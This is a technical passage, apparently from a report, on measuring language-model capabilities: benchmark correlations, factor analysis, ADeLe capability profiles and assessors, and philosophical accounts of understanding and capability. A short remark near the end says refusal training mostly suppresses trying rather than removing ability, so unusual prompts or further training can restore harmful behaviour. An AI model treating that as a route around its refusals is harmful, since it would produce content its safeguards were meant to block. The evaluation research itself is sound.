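The capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but the pattern of agreement did not separate the capabilities, except for summarisation. Rankings on tests of reasoning often matched rankings on tests of knowledge as closely as they matched rankings on other tests of reasoning. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which guessing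 scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, so the two capabilities were no easier to tell apart than two tests of the same one.

The method could detect a difference where one existed. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one of each, separate scores raised the AUC by 0.062.

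Desai and colleagues found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they classified formats only by whether the test used a language model as judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

They also found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing, because it ranks models more like a reasoning test does. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both mistakes lower the accuracy score equally.

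Desai and colleagues had no group of theory of mind benchmarks, but the check they used for BBQ would work for the story test. The tester would compare the story test's average correlation with other theory of mind tests to its average correlation with reading comprehension tests. If the correlation with reading comprehension is clearly higher, the story test is probably measuring reading. Factual questions about the same stories are also a useful comparison, because they share the format, length and vocabulary. Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered such questions well and the belief questions badly, so the two skills were separate at least in that model.

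### Prediction

A test of theory of mind is more useful if its scores predict an outcome people care about, such as whether a model will notice that a pupil has misunderstood an explanation. The tester has to choose this outcome in advance. It should not be performance on another set of short stories, because a high correlation could then mean only that some models are better at stories than others.

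Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating them in Slater and colleagues' simulated world, which gives a reason to doubt that such questions predict performance. But a gap in one model does not settle this, because models that answer well might still act better than those that answer badly. To find out, a tester could give 30 models the story test and then have each one tutor partners who lack some of its information. The comparison should include each model's average score on unrelated tests, because the theory of mind score adds nothing if that average predicts tutoring success just as well.

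### From a correlation table to factors

With dozens of tests, comparing correlations one pair at a time becomes impractical. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called **latent factors**, that would explain the whole table. Suppose a tester gives 100 models three tests and finds these correlations (invented):

| | Beliefs | Space | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
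| Space | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The simplest explanation is that one factor affects all three scores:

score on a test = loading × factor + error

A test's loading is the strength of the factor's effect on that test. If the errors are independent and all variables are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, on each test therefore reproduces the table exactly. Squaring the loading shows that the factor accounts for 80% of the variance between models on each test. The other 20% is specific to the test or random.

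In real tables, a single factor may leave some tests more closely correlated than it predicts, in which case the researcher adds another factor. One common way to decide when to stop is to analyse random data of the same size and keep only the factors that explain more than the corresponding factors in the random data. Finally, the researcher names each factor based on which tests load on it. The name is an interpretation, and another researcher might choose a different one.

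Principal component analysis is a similar method, but it makes no allowance for error. It looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. With three equal correlations, the first component's share is:

(1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.87

The component captures 87% of the variance, more than the factor's 80%, because it also absorbs some of what is specific to each test.

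### Three factors, one factor or two components

Researchers who applied these methods to language models got conflicting results. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. David Ilić found a single general factor the same year. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI found two components, general capability and "Claudiness", a trait associated with Anthropic's Claude models.

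The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in the models and tests. Factor analysis misses abilities that the models all have or all lack, so the factors can change with each new generation of models. The choice of tests can also change the factors. Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, which could hardly reveal a separate social ability.

The studies also differ less than the numbers suggest. Ryan Kearns, a reviewer in Bean's team, describes two of them in more detail in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The three-factor study had 34 tasks but only 29 models, its statistical fit fell below the usual standard, and its factors were correlated with one another. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, but could not get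 an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that affected every test, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. In both studies, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.56 in the first and 0.73 in the second.

### The effect of model size

A general factor might reflect only the size of the models, since language models vary enormously in size and larger ones tend to do better on most tests. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age, but the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age.

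Suppose that each of the three tests above also correlates at 0.88 with size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters. The formula for a partial correlation gives the correlation that remains between two tests once size is taken into account:

(0.8 − 0.88 × 0.88) / (1 − 0.88²) = 0.0256 / 0.2256 ≈ 0.11

The first component's share then falls from 87% to (1 + 0.11 + 0.11) / 3, or about 41%. Three unrelated tests would give 33%, so almost none of the general factor remains.

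These numbers are an extreme case. Kearns examined 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for models that anyone can download. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and adjusting for model size lowered it only to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

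### Separating size from capability

Kearns's structured capabilities model builds size into the factor analysis. It assumes that size affects each capability and that the capabilities, plus some error, determine the scores:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

Because scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100%, Kearns also put them on a scale that stretches differences at both ends. The thesis compares four versions, each with five factors, to show what each change contributed. RMSEA measures how badly a version fits the data. Researchers usually accept values up to 0.10 and consider values up to 0.06 excellent.

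| Scores | Size included | RMSEA | Largest factors, as shares of the variance that the factors explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | – |
| Rescaled | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Including size made the fit slightly worse by this measure, but it improved two others that weigh fit against complexity. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row was a proxy for size and that the general factor of Ilić and Gignac probably was too. The third row casts doubt on this explanation. Once the scores were rescaled, the dominant factor split into much the same three parts whether or not the analysis included size, so the rescaling seems to have caused the split. Size also explained only 25% of the differences between models on Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

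The three large factors in the full model are at least easy to interpret. The first affects simple tasks such as counting objects, and even fairly small models do well on it. The second affects tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and affects tasks that require keeping track of changes over several steps. These include a task about the order of events and one about shuffled objects, so the factor may reflect an ability to follow a sequence of steps rather than a separate temporal ability.

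Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18, then learned how those capabilities relate to scores on the left-out task, using only the 80% of models that scored lowest on it. Kearns then used this relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the squared error of these predictions, averaged over all 19 tasks, where lower is better.

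| Method | Error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Model size alone was a much worse predictor than either set of capabilities, which is further evidence that test scores reflect more than size. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of the total gap came from the task about the order of events. Without that task, the error would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

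Kearns used only multiple-choice tasks, so the study could not separate the effects of capability and format on the scores. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 and included only downloadable models, many of which were probably variants of one another. Kearns dropped only models with missing results, whereas Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates.

### One general ability or many

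The best evidence for a general factor is that strong correlations recur across different samples of models and tests, even after adjusting for size. A general factor need not be the same as size, because better data and training methods may improve many abilities at once without adding parameters. The results of Desai and colleagues fit this explanation, although the researchers did not adjust for overall ability, and shared formats may have raised some of the correlations.

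One argument that language models have many distinct capabilities is that individual models have uneven abilities. The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to call these abilities "jagged" while believing that only one to three capabilities underlie them. GPT-5, for example, scored very unevenly in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. There is also some evidence that different kinds of development improve different abilities. In the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled, knowledge depended mostly on size, while logic and mind modelling were better in models trained to reason at length.

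The two positions are compatible, since the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has both a general ability and many narrower ones. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, so splitting the dominant factor into three does not rule out a general ability behind them. Correlations across models also cannot show that two abilities are the same. If every developer improves spatial reasoning and theory of mind at the same time, scores for both will rise together even if the models use quite different processes for each.

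More data of the same kind will therefore not settle whether these capabilities are separate. A better study would compare models of similar size and date but different training, and would measure each capability with at least three tests, in several formats. Developers could also train some copies of one model on problems about beliefs and others on problems about spatial layouts, then test every copy on both. If each kind of training improved only its own capability, including in formats not used in training, that would be strong evidence that the capabilities are separate. If each kind improved both capabilities equally, a general ability would be the better explanation.

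Prediction is the more direct test for somebody who only wants to forecast how a model will perform. The tester can predict results on a new set of belief problems from one overall score, then add a separate theory of mind score and see whether the prediction error falls. Zhou and colleagues point out that the studies by Burnell and Ilić offer only rough guidance about new tasks, based on which abilities those tasks seem to need. Neither study can therefore show whether a model with a high overall score but a low theory of mind score would fail.

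## Predicting success on new tasks from a capability profile

An average score shows what share of items a model gets right, but not which ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't show how the model's chances differ between the easiest and hardest problems. It is also a poor guide to other mathematics tests, whose problems may be easier or harder. Intuition adds little, since people in a study by Nicholas Carlini did only slightly better than chance at guessing whether GPT-4 would answer particular questions correctly.

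To predict success on one item, a tester needs to know what the item demands and how much of each capability the model has. Suppose a model's **capability profile** is 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four capabilities, and an item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands level 4 on the second capability and the model is only at level 2. The comparison also explains the failure. ADeLe produces both a demand profile for each item and a capability profile for each model. Zhou and colleagues also used its 18 demand scales to audit benchmarks.

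### Rating the items

GPT-4o rated each of the 16,108 items on 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received the item and the scale's written rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The nineteenth rating, for guessing, is based on the answer format. A question with four options gets 75, because a random guess is wrong 75% of the time.

The levels refer to people in general, so they don't depend on how other AI models perform. Roughly, an item is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who could solve it, and at level 4 if the group would need to be 10,000 people. These numbers guided the design of the scales, but the raters judge each item from the rubric's descriptions.

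Five people checked GPT-4o's ratings on about 50 items for each scale. Their agreement before discussion averaged 0.83, on an index where researchers usually accept 0.7. The levels they settled on after discussion agreed with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for mind modelling and 0.89 for spatio-physical reasoning. These last two figures are less impressive than they look, because Zhou and colleagues show that the people and GPT-4o agreed on level 0 for more than half of the items on both scales. Agreement is easy on items that clearly don't require the ability, such as a chemistry question rated for mind modelling.

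### From answers to a curve

The next step is to run the model on all the items, grade its answers and plot its success rate against the demand level, separately for each capability. Most items demand several capabilities at once, so a failure could have many causes. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by including an item on a capability's plot only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand for that capability. A geometry problem at level 3 for spatial reasoning and level 5 for mathematical knowledge is left off the spatial plot, because a model that fails it may not know the mathematics.

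They then fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% in the shape of a stretched S:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(slope × (demand − capability)))

Here e is about 2.718. When the demand equals the capability, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope determines how quickly that chance falls as demand rises around that point. For an invented model with a capability of 3.2 and a slope of 1.5, the chance of success at demand level 2 is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)), or 86%. The table also gives the chances for a second invented model with the same capability and a gentler slope.

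| Demand level | Slope 1.5 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 65% |
| 3 | 57% | 52% |
| 4 | 23% | 40% |
| 5 | 6% | 29% |

A model with a capability of 3.2 gets only 57% of level 3 items right with the steeper slope and 52% with the gentler one, so a score of 3.2 does not mean that the model can do everything up to level 3. Demand level also predicts success much better for the model with the steeper slope.

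Two technical choices affect the results. First, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and give it half of the total weight in the fit. This makes every curve fall eventually, even if the real data do not. Second, they define capability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For the first invented model, the area is 3.21, almost the same as the 50% point. But a weak model with a slope of 0.5 that succeeds on 38% of items at level 0, and on fewer at higher levels, would get a capability of about 0.9 even though it never reaches 50%.

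Zhou and colleagues use Meta's Llama-3.1-405B to show how a capability estimate differs from an average. On 3,785 items in which knowledge of the natural sciences is the highest or joint-highest demand, the model's average score was 62%, and its capability estimated from the curve was 4.3. If a tester repeated each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the estimate would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level, and therefore the curve, would stay the same.

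The estimate is stable because the fit uses the success rate at each level, and copies of an item do not change that rate. New items at level 5 are a harder test, because if they were difficult in a way the rubric misses, both the success rate at that level and the estimate would fall.

The curve can also explain results that seem contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. The two scores could support opposite claims about whether the model can reason. The easy problems mostly demand about level 3 of quantitative and logical reasoning, while more of the hard ones demand level 4. If a model's capability lies between these levels, one more level of demand greatly lowers its success rate, as it does for the first invented model. The drop would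 be far smaller for a much stronger or weaker model.

### Profiles of older and newer models

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models on the full battery, which combines 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Six were from OpenAI, five were Meta's Llama models, and four were models DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Babbage-002, with 1.3 billion parameters, and Davinci-002, with 175 billion, were the closest to the original GPT-3. They answered 10% and 16% of the items correctly, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71% for GPT-4o.

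Both older models scored very low across the profile, partly because their developer had not trained them to follow instructions. They often repeated the question instead of answering it, so their profiles probably understate what they could do with better elicitation, such as the worked examples that raised many of GPT-3's scores.

On mind modelling, the clearest difference was between models that reason at length before answering and those that do not. Ordinary models generally stopped succeeding at around level 4, while some reasoning models still had a fair chance of success above level 5. Even the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model benefited from reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps a model separate what is true from what the people in a question think is true.

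In spatial reasoning, by contrast, the small DeepSeek models did comparatively badly, although they too reasoned at length. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this capability requires both written reasoning and a large model.

The evidence for both findings is limited because the benchmarks contain few suitable items. The table gives the number of items used for most models' curves, with logical reasoning for comparison.

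| Capability | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind modelling | 53 | 138 | 139 | 13 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 8 | 59 | 321 | 230 |
| Logical reasoning | 99 | 906 | 1,864 | 337 |

Only 13 items are at level 5 for mind modelling, so a single answer changes the success rate by nearly 8 percentage points. The content of the items is also a problem. None of the 20 benchmarks was designed to test theory of mind, and *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists only one task named for spatial reasoning, with 34 items. People and GPT-4o both put one item at level 5 for mind modelling that describes a celebrity who will be harmed by gossip whether she denies it or stays silent. It asks which of four conclusions must be true, so it is largely a logic puzzle. A level 5 spatial item requires advanced geometry, because it asks how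 many points lie on at least two of eight curves drawn around a triangle.

The spatial curves have another weakness. Zhou and colleagues looked separately at items where a given capability was the highest demand. Success on these items tended to fall as that demand rose, except on the spatial scale. They attribute the exception to the choice of benchmarks. A curve that has to fall fits such data poorly, so the artificial point at level 20 may strongly influence a model's spatial estimate. This part of the profile would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a model for a job involving maps or furniture.

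### Predicting individual answers

An **assessor** is a separate statistical model that predicts whether a given model will succeed on a given item. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the model's right and wrong answers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the item's 19 ratings, such as whether its demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The trained assessor estimates the model's chance of success on new items.

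AUROC, which Desai and colleagues called AUC, measures how well an assessor separates a model's successes from its failures. It is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppose an assessor gave chances of 90%, 70% and 40% to three items that the model got right, and 60% and 20% to two that it got wrong. Of the six possible pairs, only the pair of 40% and 60% is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

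AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. An assessor that predicted a 3% chance of success for every success and 2% for every failure would score a perfect 1, although its percentages would be useless. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates among items with similar predictions.

The table compares the demand-based assessor with two others that worked from the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used GloVe, a standard way of turning words into lists of numbers. Each entry gives AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. The averages give more weight to models with higher scores.

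| New items from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.81 (3.2) |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.74 (4.7) |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.69 (12.1) | 0.48 (11.4) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama model separated successes from failures as well as the demand-based assessor did, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor. The demand-based assessor took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings were available. Its advantage over the text-based assessors grew on unfamiliar material, probably because they had learned features of particular benchmarks that did not carry over to others.

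In a summary of the work for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the success of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUROC for these two models on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87. AUROC can differ greatly from the percentage of correct predictions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the items correctly, so a program that always predicted success for o1 would be right 84% of the time. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because it would make the same prediction for every item.

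Some models were also much harder to predict than others. The assessor for GPT-4o still had an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but the AUROC of o1's assessor fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar ones. The battery has few items that are very difficult for o1, so its assessor had fewer failures to train on. This is a concern for applying the method to the stronger models of 2026.

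### How much the detailed ratings add

An assessor can succeed for reasons that have little to do with capabilities. To find out which ratings matter, Zhou and colleagues trained other assessors with less information. They also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and used that number as an assessor's only input.

| Information about the item | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
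|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except unusualness, volume and guessing | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, volume and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the detailed ratings raise the AUROC by 0.11 over a single difficulty rating. The gain is only about 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks, which are closer to the situation of someone who wants to use a model for a new task. ADeLe's advantage is therefore modest for the hardest kind of prediction, although Zhou and colleagues describe its advantage over such baselines as large. But the detailed ratings can also help explain a failure by showing whether an item was hard because of its logic, subject or length, which a single rating can't do.

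The researchers shuffled each of the 19 ratings among the items in turn, and the predictions worsened least when they shuffled mind modelling. Few items demand mind modelling, so the assessor could rarely use that rating. The result therefore doesn't show that theory of mind is unimportant for predicting success.

The random forest learns directly from the demands and the language model's record of right and wrong answers, without using the capability profile. To test the profile itself, Zhou and colleagues wrote a formula that needs no training. For each scale, it puts the gap between capability and demand into a logistic curve with a slope of 1, then it averages the results together with the chance of guessing correctly.

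As a simplified example, suppose a model is at level 3.2 for mind modelling and 5 for logic, and an item demands levels 4 and 2 respectively. The model's chances of meeting each demand separately are 31% and 95%. Their ordinary average is 63%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is lower, at 54%, because it gives more weight to the weaker chance. Zhou and colleagues got the best results from a type of average between these two, which reached an AUROC of 0.76 over the whole battery, with a calibration error of 10.6 points.

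The profile alone therefore helps predict which items a model will get right, but the percentages from the formula are too inaccurate to rely on. The result also somewhat overstates how well the profile predicts success, because the researchers estimated the capabilities from answers to the same battery. For a new task, an assessor is better if the tester can train one.

### Scales that depend on other models

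Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, also uses logistic curves. It starts from a table of who answered which items correctly and estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every item together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only the gap between the two matters:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A second version adds a slope for each item, and a third adds a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing. One practical use is to find a small set of informative items and use them to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark.

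Standard item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from test-takers' answers, so it cannot predict success on an item that nobody has tried, whereas ADeLe gets demand levels from a description of the item. An extension called the linear logistic test model can predict success on untried items because it calculates difficulty from a list of their features. It is one of the methods most similar to ADeLe, but it gives each test-taker one overall ability instead of a profile.

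The scale is also relative. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so researchers have to choose a zero point, often the average of the group. If they add ten stronger models and recalculate, an old model's score falls even though its answers are the same. Keeping some reference models or items fixed limits this problem, but the estimates still depend on the data in the table. Zhou and colleagues argue that the problem is bigger with AI models than with people, because a new generation of models arrives every year.

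The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates one general capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 80% on a hard benchmark and model B scores 50%. B also scores 80% on an easier benchmark that A has not taken. On the hard benchmark, A's odds of success are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so A's odds are four times as high. If this ratio also holds on the easier benchmark, where B's odds are 4 to 1, A's odds will be 16 to 1, which is a score of about 94%.

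This is a convenient way to follow overall progress and to estimate a missing average. It would not show that A is excellent at mathematics and poor at working out what people believe, because each model has only one number. That number also depends on which models and benchmarks the index includes. An index with many mathematics tests will give higher scores to models that are good at mathematics.

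ADeLe profiles a model without using other models' answers, so adding a model does not change existing profiles. But its results depend on the rubrics and on the language model that applies them.

### Weaknesses of the first version

A language model that rates test items might make the same mistakes in rating them as in answering them. This is a particular worry with GPT-4o, which rated the items, was one of the 15 models tested, and had the most predictable successes. Zhou and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3 repeat the ratings. The AUROC hardly changed (0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks), and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on familiar tasks, so its use as the rater does not explain the result. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model agreed less well with people's and gave somewhat worse predictions.

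Irrelevant details can also affect the ratings. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92 on average, but only at 0.85 for mind modelling. Conversely, two wordings of a question normally get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently, so no assessor based on these ratings can predict failures caused by wording.

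The first version of ADeLe covers only text and has no proper scale for navigation, so it cannot be used to predict how well a model will read a floor plan or guide a robot through a building. The ADeLe Team says researchers can extend the method to images and robotics, which would require new rubrics as well as new items.

The tested models are old by 2026 standards. Since o1 often succeeded at level 5, newer models would probably have high success rates at every level, and the top of each curve would be mostly extrapolated. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the items now rated 5 or above into levels from 5 to 10. That would keep the existing levels comparable, but it requires much harder items.

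All the predictive results come from the team that built ADeLe. In a more demanding test, other researchers would publish predictions of a new model's performance on newly written tasks, then run the model and compare. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites outsiders to contribute results, rate other benchmarks and add new levels or dimensions. The cost of such work need not be prohibitive, because a reduced battery of 6,179 items gives nearly the same profiles as the full one.

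A tester could start by addressing the shortage of items about other minds. Most models' mind-modelling curves are based on only 343 items, so the 200 questions in the hypothetical story test would be a large addition. The tester would first have to rate the questions and check that they cover several levels. If nearly all were simple false-belief questions at the same level, they would improve one point on the curve and leave the top of the scale as uncertain as before.

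## Finding out what the model has learned

A capability profile can predict which items a model will get right without showing how it gets them right. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object has fallen. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements. The other uses a law of physics:

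distance = 0.5 × g × t²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time in seconds. On the test, the table is right 83% of the time and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, it can't answer a user who asks about 2.5 seconds. The formula gives 30.6 metres, which will usually be close.

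Language models can also answer correctly by using a shortcut, such as naming whichever place a story mentions first. If the shortcut gives the right answer for every story in a test, a model that uses it will score as well as one that tracks what the characters see. A tester needs evidence beyond the score to find out which method the model has learned.

### Five views of understanding

Participants in the 2020 workshop on GPT-3 disagreed about what would count as understanding language. Tamkin and colleagues recorded several positions, which are easier to compare using a single example. Mina hangs her keys on a hook and goes out, and her flatmate moves them to a drawer. When asked where Mina will look, a model answers "on the hook".

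Some participants thought that understanding required intention, or the ability to respond to requests in the real world. By that standard, the answer about the hook is not enough to show understanding, since the model cannot fetch the keys and may not mean anything by its reply. Connecting it to a robot would let it fetch the keys, but it might still not mean anything by what it says. Written questions could not settle whether the model has intentions.

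Others proposed a weaker requirement, robustness, which GPT-3 also failed to meet. A robust model can handle examples that confuse AI systems but not people. Being mostly right may not be enough if the model makes its mistakes on rare but important inputs. A tester can check for robustness by changing the story so that Mina watches from the doorway while her flatmate moves the keys. The model should now answer "in the drawer".

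On a third view, a model must have causal knowledge. Mina will look on the hook because she did not see the keys move, and a model that picks the hook only because the story mentions it first has found a correlation, not the cause. Some participants expected language models always to depend on such correlations. One replied that a large enough body of text contains "natural experiments", like those economists study when a new law applies on one side of a border but not the other. A model might similarly learn how seeing affects belief from stories in which a character happens to see or miss an event. To test this, researchers can change only what Mina sees, and then change only the order in which the story mentions the hook and the drawer.

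Some participants rejected any sharp line between understanding and not understanding. One quoted a physicist who said he understood thermodynamics only the third time he taught it. Similarly, a model might be right about what Mina believes but wrong about what her flatmate thinks Mina believes. This is a reason to report levels of understanding instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

The last group doubted that understanding mattered, and pointed out that somebody who spoke no French had won the French Scrabble championships. If an app only has to guess where people will look for their keys, its users don't need to care how it does so, as long as it guesses well. But the Scrabble champion would struggle to order lunch in French. Understanding matters only when somebody wants to rely on the model for tasks that the test doesn't cover.

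### What it means to have a capability

A long-standing view in philosophy is that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this to machines, proposing roughly that a model has a capability if, under some set of test conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the same definition.

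The "if it tried" clause deals with two opposite errors. One is to conclude from a failure that the capability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child who gets a false-belief question wrong may simply have misunderstood the wording. Similarly, a language model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

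The other error is to accept coincidental successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He might have seen these vases before and memorised their labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. Either way, he would get a perfect score without being able to detect a forgery.

It is hard to say what "trying" means for a program that may have no intentions. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by looking for the best explanation of the output. A model counts as trying to add if its output is better explained as an attempt at addition than as anything else, such as repeating a number from the prompt. Their behavioural test has two conditions:

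- The output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when the tester changes something that does not matter.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. Its answer should change if the tester replaces 23 with 24, but stay the same if the tester rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model prompted to output 57 for every question will get 23 + 34 right but fail the first test, because it will also answer 57 for 24 + 34. A model prompted to output a random number between 50 and 60 may answer 57 by luck, but it will probably give a different number when the question is reworded, and so fail the second test.

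A model that multiplies would meet both conditions too, so meeting them does not prove that a model is adding. The tester also needs a question for which the rival explanations predict different answers. For example, changing 23 and 34 to 24 and 33 leaves the sum at 57 but changes the product from 782 to 792.

Harding and Sharadin would discard every answer that fails a preselected test of whether the model was trying, and calculate the success rate on the rest. This could overstate an erratic model's ability. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 sums correctly however they are worded, and gives varying wrong answers to the other 40. Those 40 would count as cases of not trying, so the model would score 60 out of 60. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. A tester who follows their procedure should therefore publish the number of discarded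 answers.

The account helps explain some common practices. Worked examples in a prompt help a model try the right task, while an instruction to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying. Comparisons between models should use the best conditions for each, since a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it less likely to try and leaves the capability in place, so an unusual prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

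Refusal also produces the hardest case for the account. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to write hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success.

A model's behaviour alone cannot always show how it produces its outputs. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input should change the output, so the tester has few irrelevant changes to try. Two different processes may also produce the same outputs under all conditions. In such cases the tester has to look inside the model.

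### Altered items

The simplest way to apply these ideas is to change the items and see whether the score falls. Fodor reviews results from GSM-Symbolic, which makes new versions of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Scores fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. When the researchers added a statement that looked important but did not affect the answer, scores fell by up to 65 points, and the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell by 17. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026.

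A small drop can hide a great deal of memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the original answers and solves the remaining problems at a rate p, which is also its score on the altered versions:

original score = m + (1 − m) × p

If the original score is 90% and the altered score is 81%, the model would have memorised a share m = (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) of the answers, or about 47%. The score drops by only nine points because the model could have solved most of those problems anyway. The calculation assumes that the two versions are equally hard and that the model had not memorised the easiest problems in particular.

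Changing the numbers in a problem would already have made memorised answers useless, so they cannot explain most of a 65-point drop. The irrelevant statement must have misled the models in some other way. They may have learned that every number in a school problem must be used, which is true of most school problems. People fall for irrelevant details too, so only a comparison with people on the same items can show that the weakness is peculiar to machines. Strachan and colleagues found that people failed half of Ullman's altered stories.

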